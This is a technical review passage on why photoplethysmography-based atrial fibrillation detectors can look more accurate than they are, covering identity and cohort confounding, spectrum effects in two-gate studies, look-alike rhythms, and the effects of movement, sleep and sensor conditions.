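One of the 15 models that Moulaeifard and colleagues tested used only measures of how irregular the intervals between pulses were. Irregularity is the main sign of AF in a PPG trace, yet this model had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Standard measures of heart rate variability had reached 0.717 in the 2020 follow-up to the Jawbone study, which included only cardioversion patients. The best networks used the raw signal and reached 0.85, which at face value suggests that they were using something other than the rhythm. There are at least two other explanations for the gap, and they have different implications for the 0.85.

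The software may have failed to find the beats. About 70% of DeepBeat's windows are labeled "poor" for signal quality, though most of these ratings came from a model, and Das and colleagues found obvious mistakes in them. If the software misses some beats and counts movement as others, the intervals look irregular in everyone, and exercise would make the non-AF group look especially irregular. Moulaeifard and colleagues report that adding measures of signal quality to the model improved it in initial experiments. That fits this explanation, but signal quality also helps identify the cohort, which could account for the improvement instead. The low sampling rate is a less likely cause. At 32 samples a second, the samples are 31 milliseconds apart, while the intervals in the AF example in the first section had a standard deviation of about 130 milliseconds.

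If beat detection was the problem, the networks' 0.85 could be genuine. A network that works on the raw signal does not need a separate program to find the beats, and it may recover a rhythm from a noisy trace where that program fails.

The labels may also be wrong, because they come from the patients' history, as Harris and colleagues note. Some windows labelled AF may contain sinus rhythm, particularly if any were recorded after the shock. Others may contain atrial flutter, a related arrhythmia in which the pulse is often regular. The preprint, *DeepBeat* (2020), included patients with flutter in the cardioversion group, while the published version mentions only AF. DeepBeat has no ECG recordings for these patients against which to check the labels.

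A simple calculation puts limits on this explanation. Suppose a fraction m of the windows labelled AF are really in sinus rhythm, and a perfect rhythm detector gives every window its true rhythm. The detector puts every correctly labelled AF window above every non-AF window. The mislabelled ones tie with the non-AF windows, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore

(1 − m) × 1 + m × ½ = 1 − m/2.

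Label errors may have contributed to the 0.52, but they could explain it alone only if 96% of the AF labels were wrong, which is not credible for patients who had come to hospital to have their AF treated.

Label errors could easily explain why the best networks got no further than an AUC of 0.85, since errors in only 30% of the AF labels would be enough. But they could also make the 0.85 more suspicious. If the dataset included all the post-shock recordings and labelled them as AF, and every shock worked, half of the AF labels would be wrong. A perfect rhythm detector would then have an AUC of 0.75, and a network could exceed this only by using information other than the rhythm, such as signs of which cohort a recording came from. This is unlikely, because Moulaeifard and colleagues describe the cardioversion recordings as made before treatment. But without ECGs, nobody can establish what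 share of the labels is wrong, or how much of the 0.85 reflects AF.

### Recognising the person instead of the disease

A related shortcut, called identity confounding, can arise when windows from the same person are in both the training and test sets. The network can then learn to recognize each person's signal and match it to that person's diagnosis. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes this type of split as common practice.

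*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease that uses only walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide because one patient walks faster than one healthy person. A classifier tested on people who were not in its training data would be right about half the time. But if each person has ten recordings, researchers might split the recordings at random into training and test sets. A test recording at 0.4 metres per second then matches training recordings from the same healthy person, so the classifier labels it correctly. Its accuracy is 100%, although it has learned nothing useful about Parkinson's disease.

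The effect is also large in real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of 30 people. When they split the data by recording, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% as the classifier trained on more of the 30. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and almost half of those studies had split their data by recording.

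People can be very easy to recognise from sensor data. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes classifiers that identified individual participants from movement data without error when the data were split by recording. Even a small overlap between training and test data is enough for this, and a random split usually produces a large one. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses 15 segments of signal from each of 35 people, 285 segments with AF and 240 without. Both totals are multiples of 15, which suggests that each person's segments all had the same label. If so, a classifier could get the label right by recognising the person. A random split that put 80% of such segments in the training set would leave each person with about 12 segments there and three in the test set.

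### What splitting by person leaves in place

Gotlibovych and colleagues split their data by person, as did Torres-Soto and Ashley. This prevents identity confounding, because a classifier can't match a test recording to a person who was not in the training set. The classifier can still match the recording to a cohort, though, because other people from that cohort were in the training set.

A simulation by Saeb and colleagues helps to show the difference. They generated each feature as

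y = aβ + bu + cv + dε,

where β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a random amount that is fixed for each person, v is a random amount that changes with each recording, and ε is the same for everyone. The sizes of these effects are a, b, c and d. With few people and a large b, individuals differ a lot and are easy to recognise. The error rate then stayed low when Saeb and colleagues split the data by recording, but rose steeply when they split it by person. They also tested the classifiers on ten newly simulated people, and the error rate was much closer to the estimate from splitting by person.

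Now add a term gκ for the effect of the cohort, where κ is +1 for someone recorded as a patient in hospital and −1 for a volunteer recorded at home. If every patient is in hospital and every healthy person is at home, κ always equals β and the feature becomes

y = (a + g)β + bu + cv + dε.

The data contain only the sum of the disease effect, a, and the cohort effect, g. Dividing the people differently into training and test sets cannot separate the two, and neither can recruiting more people in the same way. Even if the disease had no effect on the signal (a = 0), the classifier could still do well on new people recruited in that way.

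For example, let a and g both be 0.5, ignore the constant dε, and let the random differences between recordings have a standard deviation of 1. In the study, the patients' values then average +1 and the healthy people's −1, so the best threshold is 0, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. The AUC is 0.92. Now suppose everyone uses the device at home, where κ is −1. Healthy people still average −1, but people with the disease now average 0, which is exactly the threshold. Specificity stays at 84%, but sensitivity falls to 50% and the AUC to 0.76, a drop that splitting the study data by person would not have revealed.

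Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, debated how far a split by person can be trusted. Little gave the example of a study in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients. A classifier could then detect age instead of disease, even with a split by person. Worse, Little argued, readers might trust the result just because the researchers had followed the recommended procedure. Little also objected that leaving out whole people can make a classifier look worse than it is, since the training data may then lack part of the pattern it needs. That can happen in small studies, but the buyers of a screening device will not have been in its training data either, so a split by person is still the right minimum for AF detection.

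Splitting by person has since become a standard recommendation. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) assumes it and examines the statistical problems that remain. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, November 2026) used DeepBeat to study the financial cost of wrong AF predictions. Bench kept each participant in only one part of the data, with a similar share of AF in each part, and added random noise to the test signals to imitate a distribution shift. This tests how a network performs with a worse sensor but leaves the association between cohort and label intact.

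Varoquaux described a stricter way to split data from several hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn and testing the classifier on it. The equivalent for DeepBeat would be to hold out a whole cohort, but its two Stanford groups make that impossible. Without the cardioversion patients, the training set would have almost no AF, and a test set of only those patients would have no sinus rhythm to compare with the AF.

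## How patients and healthy volunteers differ as test cases

A classifier that used only the heart rhythm would not rely on shortcuts such as age or posture, but its score would still depend on which patients and volunteers the researchers recruited. Some cases of atrial fibrillation (AF) are much easier to detect than others, and some people without AF are much easier to rule out. A study that compares patients in continuous AF with healthy volunteers leaves out most of the difficult people in both groups.

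### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). They asked why many diagnostic tests, such as the one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, had seemed promising at first but later proved worthless. One cause they identified was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. This can make a test look better than it is at confirming the disease and at ruling it out.

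Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism using diseases that depend on a continuous quantity, such as blood glucose in diabetes. Every measurement contains some error, so most of the people a test misclassifies have a true value close to the cut-off. Sensitivity is high if most cases are far above the cut-off, and specificity is high if most non-cases are far below it. In their example, a pregnancy test would do better at an antenatal clinic, when tried on pregnant women and the friends who came with them, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

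Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call the two extremes the "sickest of the sick", who raise sensitivity, and the "wellest of the well", who raise specificity. The older name for this problem is "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests perform differently in different groups. An accuracy figure from a narrow group can therefore be correct for that group but misleading for others.

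### How much do two-gate studies overstate accuracy?

A two-gate study recruits people with the disease and people without it separately. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use the term for what many researchers call a diagnostic case-control study. To measure how much this design raises apparent accuracy, researchers have compared two-gate studies of a test with studies of the same test in a single clinical group. They usually compare diagnostic odds ratios. The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is the odds that a test flags someone with the disease, divided by the odds that it flags someone without it:

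DOR = [Se / (1 − Se)] / [(1 − Sp) / Sp],

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 18 of 20 people with AF and 4 of 80 without it, so its DOR is (18/2) / (4/76) = 171. A useless test has a DOR of 1.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a 1999 estimate by Lijmer and colleagues, based on 184 studies. On average, two-gate studies reported a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population did (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). At that ratio, a test with a DOR of 57 in ordinary clinical use would have a DOR of 171 in a two-gate study. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would be 88% in clinical use but appear to be 93% in the two-gate study.

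Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated this analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a DOR 4.9 times as high as studies of a clinical cohort. But only five studies, in two meta-analyses, had this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone is compatible with no inflation. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. In the other 37 case-control studies, the ratio was only 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). Choosing extreme cases and healthy controls may therefore cause most of the inflation, and recruiting cases and controls separately may add little, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this.

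The 1999 interval is narrower partly because the statistical model assumed that a design flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues used a more realistic model that let the effect vary between meta-analyses. Because the effect can vary, dividing the DOR from a two-gate study of an AF detector by three would not reliably correct it.

Most later evidence is consistent with this. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy estimates. But studies with healthy controls do not always have higher scores. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect a hip disease, reports a pooled diagnostic odds ratio of 111 for eight studies with healthy controls and 423 for four studies whose controls had other diseases.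 The two sets of studies used different systems and images, so the controls may not be the reason for the difference.

### Continuous AF and brief episodes

Patients who come for cardioversion are usually clear cases of atrial fibrillation (AF). In *Deep Learning Approaches to Detect Atrial Fibrillation Using Photoplethysmographic Signals*, Kwon, Hong and colleagues (2019) recorded 75 of these patients. All had had AF for more than a month, and 24% for more than a year. They lay on their backs with a sensor on one finger for 15 minutes before the shock and 15 minutes after it. The better of two neural networks detected AF in 99.3% of the recording windows where it was present.

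Screening aims to find people whose AF may last only minutes at a time. A five-minute episode typically overlaps eleven 30-second windows, and the first and last are only partly AF. A recording of someone in continuous AF has no such partial windows. Some detectors, such as the Jawbone network, also need time to respond, so they would miss some short episodes completely.

Short recordings are harder to classify even when the rhythm does not change. Liao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of recording length and other arrhythmias on atrial fibrillation detection*, recorded 116 AF patients with a smartwatch during hospital procedures. Their classifier's AUC rose from 0.945 with 10 heartbeats to 0.968 with 25 and 0.979 with 80. Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram*, trained and tested networks on the intensive care recordings in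 MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG. The AUC for AF was 0.88 among windows with a slow heart rate and 0.97 among those with a fast one, possibly because a window contains fewer beats when the pulse is slow.

The best evidence on intermittent AF comes from *Ambulatory Atrial Fibrillation Monitoring Using Wearable Photoplethysmography with Deep Learning* (2018), by Shen, Aliamiri and colleagues at Samsung and Stanford. They gave 29 people a wrist device and an ECG patch to wear in daily life. Thirteen were in AF throughout, two were in sinus rhythm throughout, and the other 14 changed rhythm, some with arrhythmias other than AF. The team also recorded 53 healthy volunteers who reported no symptoms of arrhythmia. They trained a 50-layer network and tested it on 30 people held out of the training data, 10 from the ECG group and 20 volunteers.

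The AUC was 94.8% on the whole test set but only 85.5% on people who had both AF and other rhythms. These people had little influence on the overall figure. They supplied 22% of the test windows, while people in AF throughout supplied 45% and people in sinus rhythm throughout supplied 33%. AF made up 50.2% of all windows, so the people with mixed rhythms must have supplied about 5 of those 50 percentage points, or 10% of the AF. By the same reasoning they supplied about 34% of the non-AF windows. The AUC compares every AF window with every non-AF window, so the share of pairs in which both windows came from people with mixed rhythms is

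0.10 × 0.34 ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5%. A watch looking for paroxysmal AF has to make exactly this kind of comparison, and the other 96.5% of pairs were probably easier on average. Healthy volunteers alone supplied about half of the non-AF windows.

Shen and colleagues suggest that accuracy dropped because these patients often had other arrhythmias, the training data included few people like them, and experts find it hard to mark exactly where one rhythm ends and another begins. Any window that contained some AF counted as AF, so a few seconds at the edge of a window were enough to make a correct "no AF" look like an error. The 85.5%, which comes from at most ten people, may therefore understate how well the network worked. But everyone in this comparison belonged to the ECG group, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of shortcuts that separated patients from volunteers.

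Movement is a less likely explanation. Shen and colleagues ranked the test windows by movement and found that including those with the most movement did not lower the AUC. The AUC was lower among the stillest 20%, perhaps because some people wore the device badly. The result is encouraging, given that the study discarded no noisy PPG. However, if the volunteers moved more than the patients, movement could have helped the network identify them, which would hide some of the damage movement did to the signal.

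### Rhythms that resemble AF

The most common look-alikes are premature beats, which come early and are often followed by a pause. Atrial flutter can also make the pulse irregular, and a pacemaker can change the rhythm in several ways. Healthy volunteers rarely have flutter or a pacemaker, and usually have fewer premature beats than patients with heart disease.

Cardioversion patients often have many premature beats after the shock restores sinus rhythm. In Kwon and colleagues' study, 29.8% of the windows recorded after the shock contained premature atrial beats. The network detected 99.3% of the AF and had a specificity of 95.9%, but specificity fell as premature beats became more frequent.

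Kwon and colleagues also tested an older method, which looks for a repeating pattern in the pulse. They say its developers had reported a specificity of 97.7% on data in which only 2.8% of the non-AF windows contained premature beats. On the cardioversion data, its specificity was 89.6%. The sensors and patients also differed, so premature beats may not account for the whole drop.

Training on more patients might reduce these errors. To imitate a larger training set, Kwon and colleagues split the data by window instead of by person. Specificity rose to 99.4% overall and was 91% in the windows with the most frequent premature beats. But this improvement is weak evidence that more patients would help, because splitting by window allows identity confounding. Successive windows also overlapped by 20 of their 30 seconds, so the training set contained large parts of many test windows.

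Liao and colleagues measured the effect of look-alikes more directly, by adding them to a test that had not included them. Their 25-beat classifier had an AUC of 0.968 and a specificity of 92.5% when the non-AF segments all came from AF patients in sinus rhythm. The team then added segments from 38 patients who were having treatment for frequent premature beats. The AUC fell to 0.926 and the specificity to 88.5%. There were 3,957 of the original non-AF segments and 3,321 new ones. If the specificity on the original segments stayed at 92.5%, the specificity on the new ones must have been

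(0.885 × 7,278 − 0.925 × 3,957) / 3,321 = 0.84.

This is only an estimate, because the reported sensitivity also changed, from 96% to 93%, even though the AF segments were the same. The classifier or its threshold therefore probably differed between the two tests. Liao and colleagues then added features to distinguish premature beats from AF and switched to a different type of model, after which the AUC returned to 0.968, with a specificity of 93.5%. So developers can deal with premature beats, at least partly, if their data contain enough of them. A study with only healthy controls would not reveal the weakness or provide the examples needed to fix it.

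Flutter and pacing seem harder to classify. Moulaeifard and colleagues tested two networks on intensive care patients who were not in the training data and calculated a separate AUC for each rhythm against all others.

| Rhythm | AUC |
|---|---|
| AF | 0.94–0.96 |
| Atrial flutter | 0.77–0.78 |
| Ventricular pacing | 0.79–0.80 |

The lower figures mean that the networks were poor at recognising flutter and pacing, but do not show how often they mistook these rhythms for AF. The AUC of 0.96 for AF is reassuring because it already counts flutter and pacing among the non-AF windows. But rare rhythms have little effect on the AUC, so a network could mistake much of the flutter for AF and still score highly.

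In a 2026 University of Turku study, *Impact of Label Granularity on Photoplethysmography Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues examined false alarms in long wrist recordings from 49 elderly hospital patients. A network trained only to separate AF from everything else had an AUC of 0.821. Its false alarms were concentrated in particular rhythms, especially premature beats that came in pairs or alternated regularly with normal beats. In an earlier abstract on the same project, Zhao and colleagues reported that the network separated AF from normal sinus rhythm relatively well, and that a similar pattern appeared in the intensive care data.

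The team also trained the network with more detailed labels that separated several non-AF rhythms. The AUC for AF fell slightly, to 0.807 with four labels and 0.799 with six, so labeling the look-alikes separately did not help the network distinguish them from AF. The look-alikes cannot explain the whole gap between these scores and the 0.96 from intensive care, because the Turku network also had far fewer patients to learn from, and wrist signals are usually noisier than finger signals.

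### An example with more premature beats

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, and AF makes up 2% of all windows. The classifier correctly leaves 99% of windows with regular sinus rhythm unflagged, but only 84% of non-AF windows with premature beats, the rate estimated from Liao and colleagues' figures. Overall specificity is the weighted average of these two rates. Every row of the table has 19 correct alarms per 1,000 windows.

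| Non-AF windows with premature beats | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 windows | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 10 | 66% |
| 3% | 98.6% | 14 | 57% |
| 6% | 98.1% | 19 | 51% |
| 15% | 96.8% | 32 | 37% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 54 | 26% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but two-thirds of its alarms are correct in the first and only a quarter in the last. The specificity of 94.5% is close to the 95.9% that Kwon and colleagues found when 30% of their sinus rhythm windows contained premature beats.

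The DOR falls more sharply, from 1,881 in the first row to 566 in the fourth, because it depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers. If 15% of the non-AF windows in real use contained premature beats, a study that excluded all of those windows would overstate the DOR by a factor of 3.3. This is close to the average of 3.0 from 1999, although the match depends on the assumed values of 99% and 84%.

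### Most people in a screening programme are healthy

A developer could reasonably object that hospital patients are the wrong comparison. Most people who wear a smartwatch do not have a pacemaker or frequent premature beats, so specificity measured in elderly inpatients would make a consumer device look worse than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues support part of this argument. In their simulations, specificity typically rises when a test moves from a high-risk clinic to a general population, because fewer of the people without the disease are close to the cut-off. The bottom row of the table describes patients just after cardioversion better than it describes the public.

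But a group can make up most of the population and still account for a minority of the errors. If a classifier with the error rates from the example tested one window from each of 1,000 people without AF, 900 with a regular pulse and 100 with frequent premature beats, it would flag 9 people in the larger group and 16 in the smaller one, or 25 in total. Testing 1,000 healthy volunteers would produce 10 false alarms, and testing 1,000 people with frequent premature beats would produce 160, so neither group alone gives the right total. A watch also tests the same wearer thousands of times, so a person with frequent premature beats may get repeated false alarms while most other wearers get few.

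Healthy volunteers are a sensible control group if they resemble the people without AF who will use the device, including those with other heart problems. Recruitment often prevents this. Shen and colleagues, for example, chose only volunteers without symptoms of arrhythmia. Liao and colleagues note that European guidelines recommend opportunistic AF screening for people over 65, who are more likely than young volunteers to have premature beats. A one-gate study, which recruits everyone by the same rule, would include such people in roughly their natural proportions.

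Using healthy volunteers as controls also doesn't make the atrial fibrillation (AF) cases more realistic. Even if the control group matched the public perfectly, a developer who recruited only patients in continuous AF could still overestimate sensitivity.

Rutjes and colleagues (2005) accept that a narrow spectrum can be useful early in a test's development. A classifier that cannot separate continuous AF from the regular pulse of a healthy volunteer is hardly worth trying on harder cases. For judging how a test will perform in practice, they recommend that two-gate studies closely mimic studies of a single clinical group.

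## How sleep, movement and recording conditions change the signal

A study could recruit a realistic mix of patients and healthy people and still record them in unrealistic conditions. A person's pulse signal changes when they are asleep, walking or wearing a loose strap. Depending on the condition, a detector may raise a false alarm, miss AF, or reject the window as too noisy to use. Many studies leave unusable windows out of their results, so readers can easily overlook them.

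### The pulse during sleep

During sleep the wrist stays still for long periods, so the signal is cleaner, with fewer unusable windows and fewer errors caused by movement. The heart also slows, often to 50 or 60 beats a minute. At 50 beats a minute, a 30-second window holds only 25 beats, compared with 40 at 80. Liao and colleagues found that detectors are less accurate with fewer beats, so they may miss some AF when the pulse is slow.

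The heart also speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. This harmless variation is usually strongest in young, healthy people at rest. In an invented example, five intervals from a young sleeper are 1.00, 1.08, 1.16, 1.12 and 1.02 seconds. Their coefficient of variation is 5.6%, about three times that of the sinus rhythm example in the first section, though far below the 18% in the AF example. But these intervals lengthen and then shorten smoothly, and only one of the middle three is longer or shorter than both its neighbours, compared with all three in the AF example.

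A detector that measures only the spread of the intervals could therefore raise false alarms in young sleepers, especially if its developers chose the threshold using older patients. A detector that also uses the order of the intervals is less likely to do so. Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops, makes the heart rate swing more widely and could also cause false alarms. Healthy volunteers are less likely than heart patients to have apnoea, so a detector tested on volunteers' overnight recordings may look better than it is.

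### What movement does to the trace

Movement shifts the sensor on the skin and changes blood flow beneath it. The resulting noise overlaps the pulse in frequency (Charlton, Marozas and colleagues, 2025, *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist*), so a simple filter cannot remove the noise without damaging the pulse signal.

During walking, the arm swings at a steady pace. If the software counts the swings as heartbeats, it measures regular intervals and may miss AF. Less rhythmic movements, such as washing dishes, hide some beats and add false ones, which can make sinus rhythm look irregular and cause a false alarm.

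*Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each error occurs. The team trained two detectors on wrist recordings from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation. One was a neural network that used the raw signal, and the other used measures of how irregular the intervals between beats were and a signal quality score. The team then simulated 20,000 clean 25-second signals, half of them with AF, and added disturbances of different kinds and lengths. The table gives the sensitivity and specificity when the disturbance lasted 12 seconds, about half the signal.

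| Disturbance | Raw-signal network | Interval-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Sensor slips on the skin | 0.40 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 |
| Forearm moves | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Hand moves | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Poor skin contact | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.73 |

For the raw-signal network, every disturbance mainly caused missed AF. A slipping sensor had the worst effect, probably because it produces swings up to ten times the size of a normal pulse. The interval-based detector also missed more AF, but poor contact caused even more false alarms, perhaps because gaps in the signal hide beats and make the intervals look irregular. The effect of movement therefore depends on both the movement and the detector, and a test on still people would not reveal either weakness.

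The team could control each simulated disturbance exactly, but real movements mix several kinds of disturbance. The simulated non-AF signals also used heartbeat timings from a database of normal sinus rhythm, so the specificities would probably be lower in people with frequent premature beats.

### Sensor, strap and skin

In *Signal Quality of Reflective-Mode Photoplethysmograms Across Anatomical Sites*, Ricci, Vivarelli and colleagues (2026) found that the wrist consistently gave the worst signal of the sites they compared, while the lips, nose and temple were about as good as the finger. A detector that works on hospital fingertip recordings may therefore get many more unusable windows from a watch.

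The height of the wrist also affects the signal. Charlton and colleagues analysed recordings from 1,142 people and calculated the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, a scale on which 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in power. The median was 18.6 decibels lying down, 13.7 sitting with the hand in the lap, and 9.0 standing with the arm hanging down, so the ratio was about nine times as high lying down as standing. When people stood with the wrist at heart height, the median was 16.6, so most of the difference came from the position of the arm. Blood pools in a lowered arm and absorbs more of the light. A weak pulse mainly produces unusable windows, but a system that analyses them anyway may miss beats and raise false alarms.

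The signal is best at intermediate strap pressure. *Mechanical Contact Conditions in Wearable Reflectance Photoplethysmography* (2026), a review, describes a laboratory experiment in which the signal-to-noise ratio rose and then fell as pressure increased. A loose strap lets the sensor slip or lose contact, causing the errors in the table above, while a very tight one restricts blood flow and weakens the pulse. Research staff who fit the strap in hospital may get a better signal than people who put on their own watch at home.

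Cold also weakens the pulse signal, because less blood reaches the skin. This probably makes more recording windows unusable in winter or outdoors, though green light is less sensitive to extreme temperatures than infrared.

The evidence on skin tone is less clear. Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin can return a weaker signal. In one of their two datasets, Charlton and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 0.8 decibels for each step towards darker skin on a six-step scale. The other dataset showed no clear fall, and only 24 of its 643 people were in the two darkest categories. The results also changed when the analysis did not adjust for the amount of light reaching the detector. The team recommend matching the lamp's brightness to the wearer's skin. A watch that does not do this would probably reject more windows from people with darker skin.

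A low sampling rate makes the timing of each beat less precise. At 25 samples a second, the samples are 40 milliseconds apart, so taking the nearest sample as the time of a beat gives a typical error of about 12 milliseconds for each beat and 16 for the interval between two beats. In the sinus rhythm example from the first section, this would raise the coefficient of variation from 1.7% to about 2.6%. The AF example would hardly change. A low sampling rate could cause a few false alarms in a detector with a very low threshold, but it matters much less than movement. It can also distort the shape of the pulse wave, which is a bigger problem for networks that use the raw signal.

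### The same patients by day and by night

Väliaho, Lipponen and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous 24-h Photoplethysmogram Monitoring Enables Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, measured how much the time of day matters. They recorded 173 patients at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland, 76 with AF and 97 in sinus rhythm, for up to 24 hours. Each patient wore a PPG wristband and a portable ECG and could move freely around the hospital. An algorithm classified each minute of the signal as usable or unusable, based on how much the wrist moved and how stable the pulse waves were.

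The team simulated a monitoring device by sliding a 30-minute frame along each recording, one minute at a time. A frame triggered an alarm if more than 40% of its minutes were usable and the detector classified more than 85% of those usable minutes as AF.

| | Night (7 pm to 7 am) | Day (7 am to 7 pm) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable signal | 67.3% | 30.5% |
| Hourly alarm sensitivity | 78.2% | 49.3% |
| PPV of alarms | 97.2% | 97.0% |

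The PPV was almost the same during the day because a frame with too little usable signal gave no alarm. If the patient was in AF, Väliaho and colleagues counted the frame as a miss. Movement therefore reduced sensitivity rather than causing false alarms. With a 10-minute frame, the average hourly sensitivity over the whole recording was 73.8%, but 18 of the 97 patients in sinus rhythm had false alarms. With a 30-minute frame, the sensitivity was 66.0% and three patients had false alarms.

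A PPV of 97% would not apply to the general public, because 44% of these patients had AF. Over the whole recording, the 30-minute frame correctly identified 72 of the 76 patients with AF and wrongly flagged three of the other 97. At these error rates, if 1,000 people were tested and 2% had AF, about 19 would be flagged correctly and 30 wrongly, so fewer than 40% of those flagged would have AF.

Väliaho and colleagues defined night by the clock, so it included evening hours when most patients were probably awake. The signal during sleep may be cleaner than the night-time signal they recorded. In *Analyzability of Photoplethysmographic Smartwatch Data by the Preventicus Heartbeats Algorithm During Everyday Life*, Merschel and Reinhardt (2022) recorded 41 healthy volunteers (average age 43) for 24 hours. The algorithm could analyse about 94% of the minutes between midnight and 6 am, but only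 55 to 60% between 9 am and 9 pm. Merschel works for the company that makes the algorithm.

Regrouped to match the Finnish definitions, the volunteers' figures are about 83% usable signal at night and 60% by day, much higher than the hospital patients' 67% and 31%, even though the volunteers were going about their normal lives. The watches and quality rules differed, so health and age may explain only part of this gap. But a study that combined two such cohorts would lose far more data from the patients than from the volunteers.

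*Beyond burden metrics* (2026) reports a smaller difference between day and night for another PPG system, with a minute-by-minute AF yield of 0.90 by day and 0.98 at night. The difference is in the same direction, but its size is hard to compare with the difference in hourly alarm sensitivity because the measures are not the same.

### One algorithm in three groups

*Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using a Novel Cardiac Ambulatory Monitor Based on Photo‐Plethysmography* (Bonomi, Schipper and colleagues, 2018) tested a wrist detector on cardioversion patients, outpatients wearing an ECG for 24 hours, and healthy volunteers. The detector measured the intervals between pulses, discarded those affected by movement, and estimated the probability of atrial fibrillation from the pattern of those that remained.

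| Group | People | Hours recorded (AF) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardioversion patients | 20 | 42 (21) | 97% | 100% |
| Outpatients | 40 | 855 (323) | 93% | 100% |
| Healthy volunteers | 120 | not stated | none in AF | above 99.8% |

Unlike the 2018 Jawbone study, this one had hundreds of hours of non-AF signal from patients, and it reported each group separately. Specificity was very high in all three groups, so including volunteers did not hide a serious false alarm problem in the patients. But a specificity rounded to 100% could be as low as 99.5%, which would allow more than two hours of false alarms in the outpatients' 532 hours without AF.

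Because of movement, the detector gave no answer for an average of 44% of the outpatients' monitoring time. This was a much larger loss than the drop in sensitivity, from 97% in cardioversion patients to 93% in outpatients.

### Rest and moderate activity

Better sensor placement can reduce data loss. In *Reliable Detection of Atrial Fibrillation with a Medical Wearable during Inpatient Conditions*, Jacobsen, Dembek and colleagues (2020) recorded 102 hospital patients with a tight band on the upper arm, and 77.2% of the 2,306 hours of signal were usable. The device classed the patients as active in about 16% of five-minute periods, though just walking on level ground could count as activity.

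The simplest detector applied a threshold to the differences between successive intervals. Its sensitivity was 95.2% and its specificity 92.5% overall, compared with 92.9% and 85.5% during activity. However, the overall figures come from the last fifth of the patients to enrol, while the activity figures appear to include all patients. Across all patients, the detector flagged 4,141 of 4,469 usable AF periods, or 92.7%, so by that comparison activity did not reduce sensitivity.

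The published numbers conflict, so it is unclear whether activity caused more false alarms. Jacobsen and colleagues report 88 false alarms during activity, which would mean a specificity of about 97%. But they also report a specificity of 85.5% and a PPV of 63.1% for the same periods, and both figures imply about 400 false alarms.

Their neural network methods kept both sensitivity and specificity above 95% during activity. This is encouraging, but the team apparently split the data by five-minute period instead of by patient, so identity confounding may have raised these figures. The patients were also in hospital, where moderate activity is gentler than a day of work or exercise.

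Another approach is to keep every window and report accuracy at each level of movement. Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Motion-Robust Multimodal Fusion of PPG and Accelerometer Signals*, using recordings from the 49 elderly patients in Turku described in the previous section. Their network, RhythmiNet, uses the pulse and the wrist's acceleration to distinguish AF, sinus rhythm and other rhythms. They ranked the test windows by movement and divided them into ten equal groups.

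The average AUC across the three rhythms fell from just over 0.83 in the stillest tenth to about 0.76 in the tenth with the most movement. Two simple models based on pulse irregularity fell below 0.60. Shen and colleagues had found no such loss with movement, but two-thirds of their test group were healthy volunteers.

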